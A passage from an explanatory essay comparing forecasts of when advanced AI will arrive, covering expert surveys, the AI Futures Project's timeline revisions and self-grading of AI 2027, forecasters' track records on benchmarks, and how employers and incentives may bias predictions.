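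Later studies have asked related questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself but disagreed about when. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Neither question is the same as whether scaling is enough, because even if it isn't, AI could discover the new methods needed.

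### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind twice

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development and reaches superintelligence in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, and his co-authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Many readers nonetheless took 2027 to be the team's central forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that basically the whole team considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The most likely year can fall well before the median if many later years are each slightly less likely.

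The authors' forecasts then moved later for most of a year before moving sharply earlier. Their milestones changed along the way, so the dates are not exactly comparable:

| When | Kokotajlo's forecast | Lifland's forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2031 | |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Errors in their model; a METR experiment in which AI slowed programmers down |
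| Late 2025 | AGI in about 2030 | 2035 | A new model with less help from AI before full automation |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | | New evidence about AI's help with coding |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | The same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Most of these revisions depended on estimates of how much AI helps the people who build it. The dates moved later when there was evidence of less help and earlier when there was evidence of more.

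*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's August forecast, shows how sensitive the dates are to this estimate. Its simplest method calculates when an Automated Coder will arrive from the speed-up that AI gives programmers:

months = *d* × log₂((*T* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

- *U* is the present speed-up. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2, meaning that programmers work twice as fast with AI.
- *T* is the speed-up at which an Automated Coder would exist, which he put at 20.
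- *d* is how long *U* − 1 takes to double, which he put at five months.

With these figures, the Automated Coder arrives after 21 months, in May 2028. If *U* is 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, it arrives in September 2027. If *U* is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study of programmers, it arrives in May 2029. The authors' own estimates therefore depended on whether they trusted employees' impressions or experiments.

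Kokotajlo found it striking that this method gave basically the same answer as two others, one based on time horizons and one based on revenue. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he guessed the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

In January, Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2035. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave at least a 35% chance that it would arrive before 2028. Such a large change within a year is reasonable if METR's estimate is right, but it also means a correction to that estimate could move the dates back by years.

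### Revisions by larger groups

Researchers' forecasts have changed unevenly between surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median forecast of even odds of human-level AI by around 2040–2050, from a survey carried out in 2012 and 2013. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved one year earlier over the six years that included GPT-3's release, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, which included ChatGPT's release. The median for full automation of labour moved later, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, and then earlier, to 2116 in 2023.

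Metaculus's median forecast for AGI changed much more, moving from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. It had reached 2031 in 2025 before moving later again. Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. In April 2025, Patel described it as 2045 or later.

Sarma and colleagues think the shift is a stronger signal because surveys, forecasting sites and computation-based models all show it. But these methods are not fully independent, because forecasters read the same news and one another's work. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters' shared social networks can lead to shared mistakes.

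Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI and found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. The 2023 survey and the 2026 expert panel both produced a date 24 years ahead. This might be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if many respondents were choosing a comfortable number of years rather than calculating a date.

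### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted in their AI 2027 scenario were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update gave 70–90%, depending on which measures the authors included and how they combined them.

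| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, at the rate reached by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When a leading AI company would reach a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | A central path from their April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

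The result for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the authors had shown in a published graph, but that graph contained an error. They also judged most of their descriptions of 2025 correct. For example, they had predicted AI assistants that could order food or manage a spreadsheet but would struggle to attract many users.

Their descriptions of mid-2026 were less accurate. They had expected China to consolidate its AI companies into a national effort, but in August they saw no sign that it had. They also overestimated how much attention AI would get from the American public, which they call their biggest error.

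The scenario's conclusion depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, the authors estimated that the actual speed-up was about 17% of what they had predicted for that point, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The change is probably partly because AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months, and partly because nobody can yet measure the speed-up well.

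The forecasters graded their own predictions, which is a weakness, but they published the individual predictions and results so that others could check them. A score of 65% or 75% is also weak evidence about the later part of the scenario, because revenue and test scores can grow as predicted in 2025 without AI taking over research in 2027.

### Who has forecast well

General forecasting panels have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and on exams. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later paper that found both groups had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, three standard tests for language models. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at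 the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute (2025) posts.

The institute's newer panel has made similar mistakes. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter gave less than 30%. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof ten months later. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. METR's results that November imply that AI could already complete tasks of about that length with that reliability.

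Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also misjudged how soon AI could do advanced mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem or produce publishable theorems.

Forecasters with a particular interest in AI were better at predicting benchmark results. In a survey about 2025, their combined forecasts of these results were about right, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half and overestimated public attention to AI. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030.

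Some company leaders have instead predicted progress too early. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. That did not happen. In January 2025, Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed.

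The panels' clearest errors concern mathematics, programming and exams, where developers can easily check answers and train for them. Nobody has comparable evidence that the panels underestimate progress in management or surgery, so these errors don't justify moving every panel's date for AGI earlier by the same amount. But the panels' poor record does make a date of 2050 a weak reason to dismiss much earlier ones, especially when a forecast relies on AI research and programming being automated first.

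### How employment and audience may bias forecasts

Company leaders have an incentive to predict powerful AI soon, because they need investors and staff. Large investments are weak independent evidence for their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that spend the most are often those making the boldest predictions, and that a firm may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a rival.

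The evidence on whether forecasts vary by employer is mixed. Field and colleagues found that university researchers were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at leading AI companies. Company staff may have a financial interest in optimism, but they also see unreleased models. Murphy and colleagues had a much larger panel of 339 experts and found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. The two results are compatible because the industry group in the larger panel was broader than the staff of a few leading companies. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and still has a median of 2040, so a person's employer doesn't determine their forecast.

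The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it campaigns for a pause in AI development, and an early date makes its case more urgent. It did publish later dates throughout 2025, even though they weakened its message. Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds world models, which he thinks language models lack, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising deep learning.

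Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Chip companies began to treat it as a schedule, since any firm that missed it would fall behind. A forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 could attract money and researchers, which would make the date more likely to be right. It could also persuade governments to slow development, which would make the forecast wrong. If the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, as the AI Futures Project's does, a slowdown would leave it untested instead.
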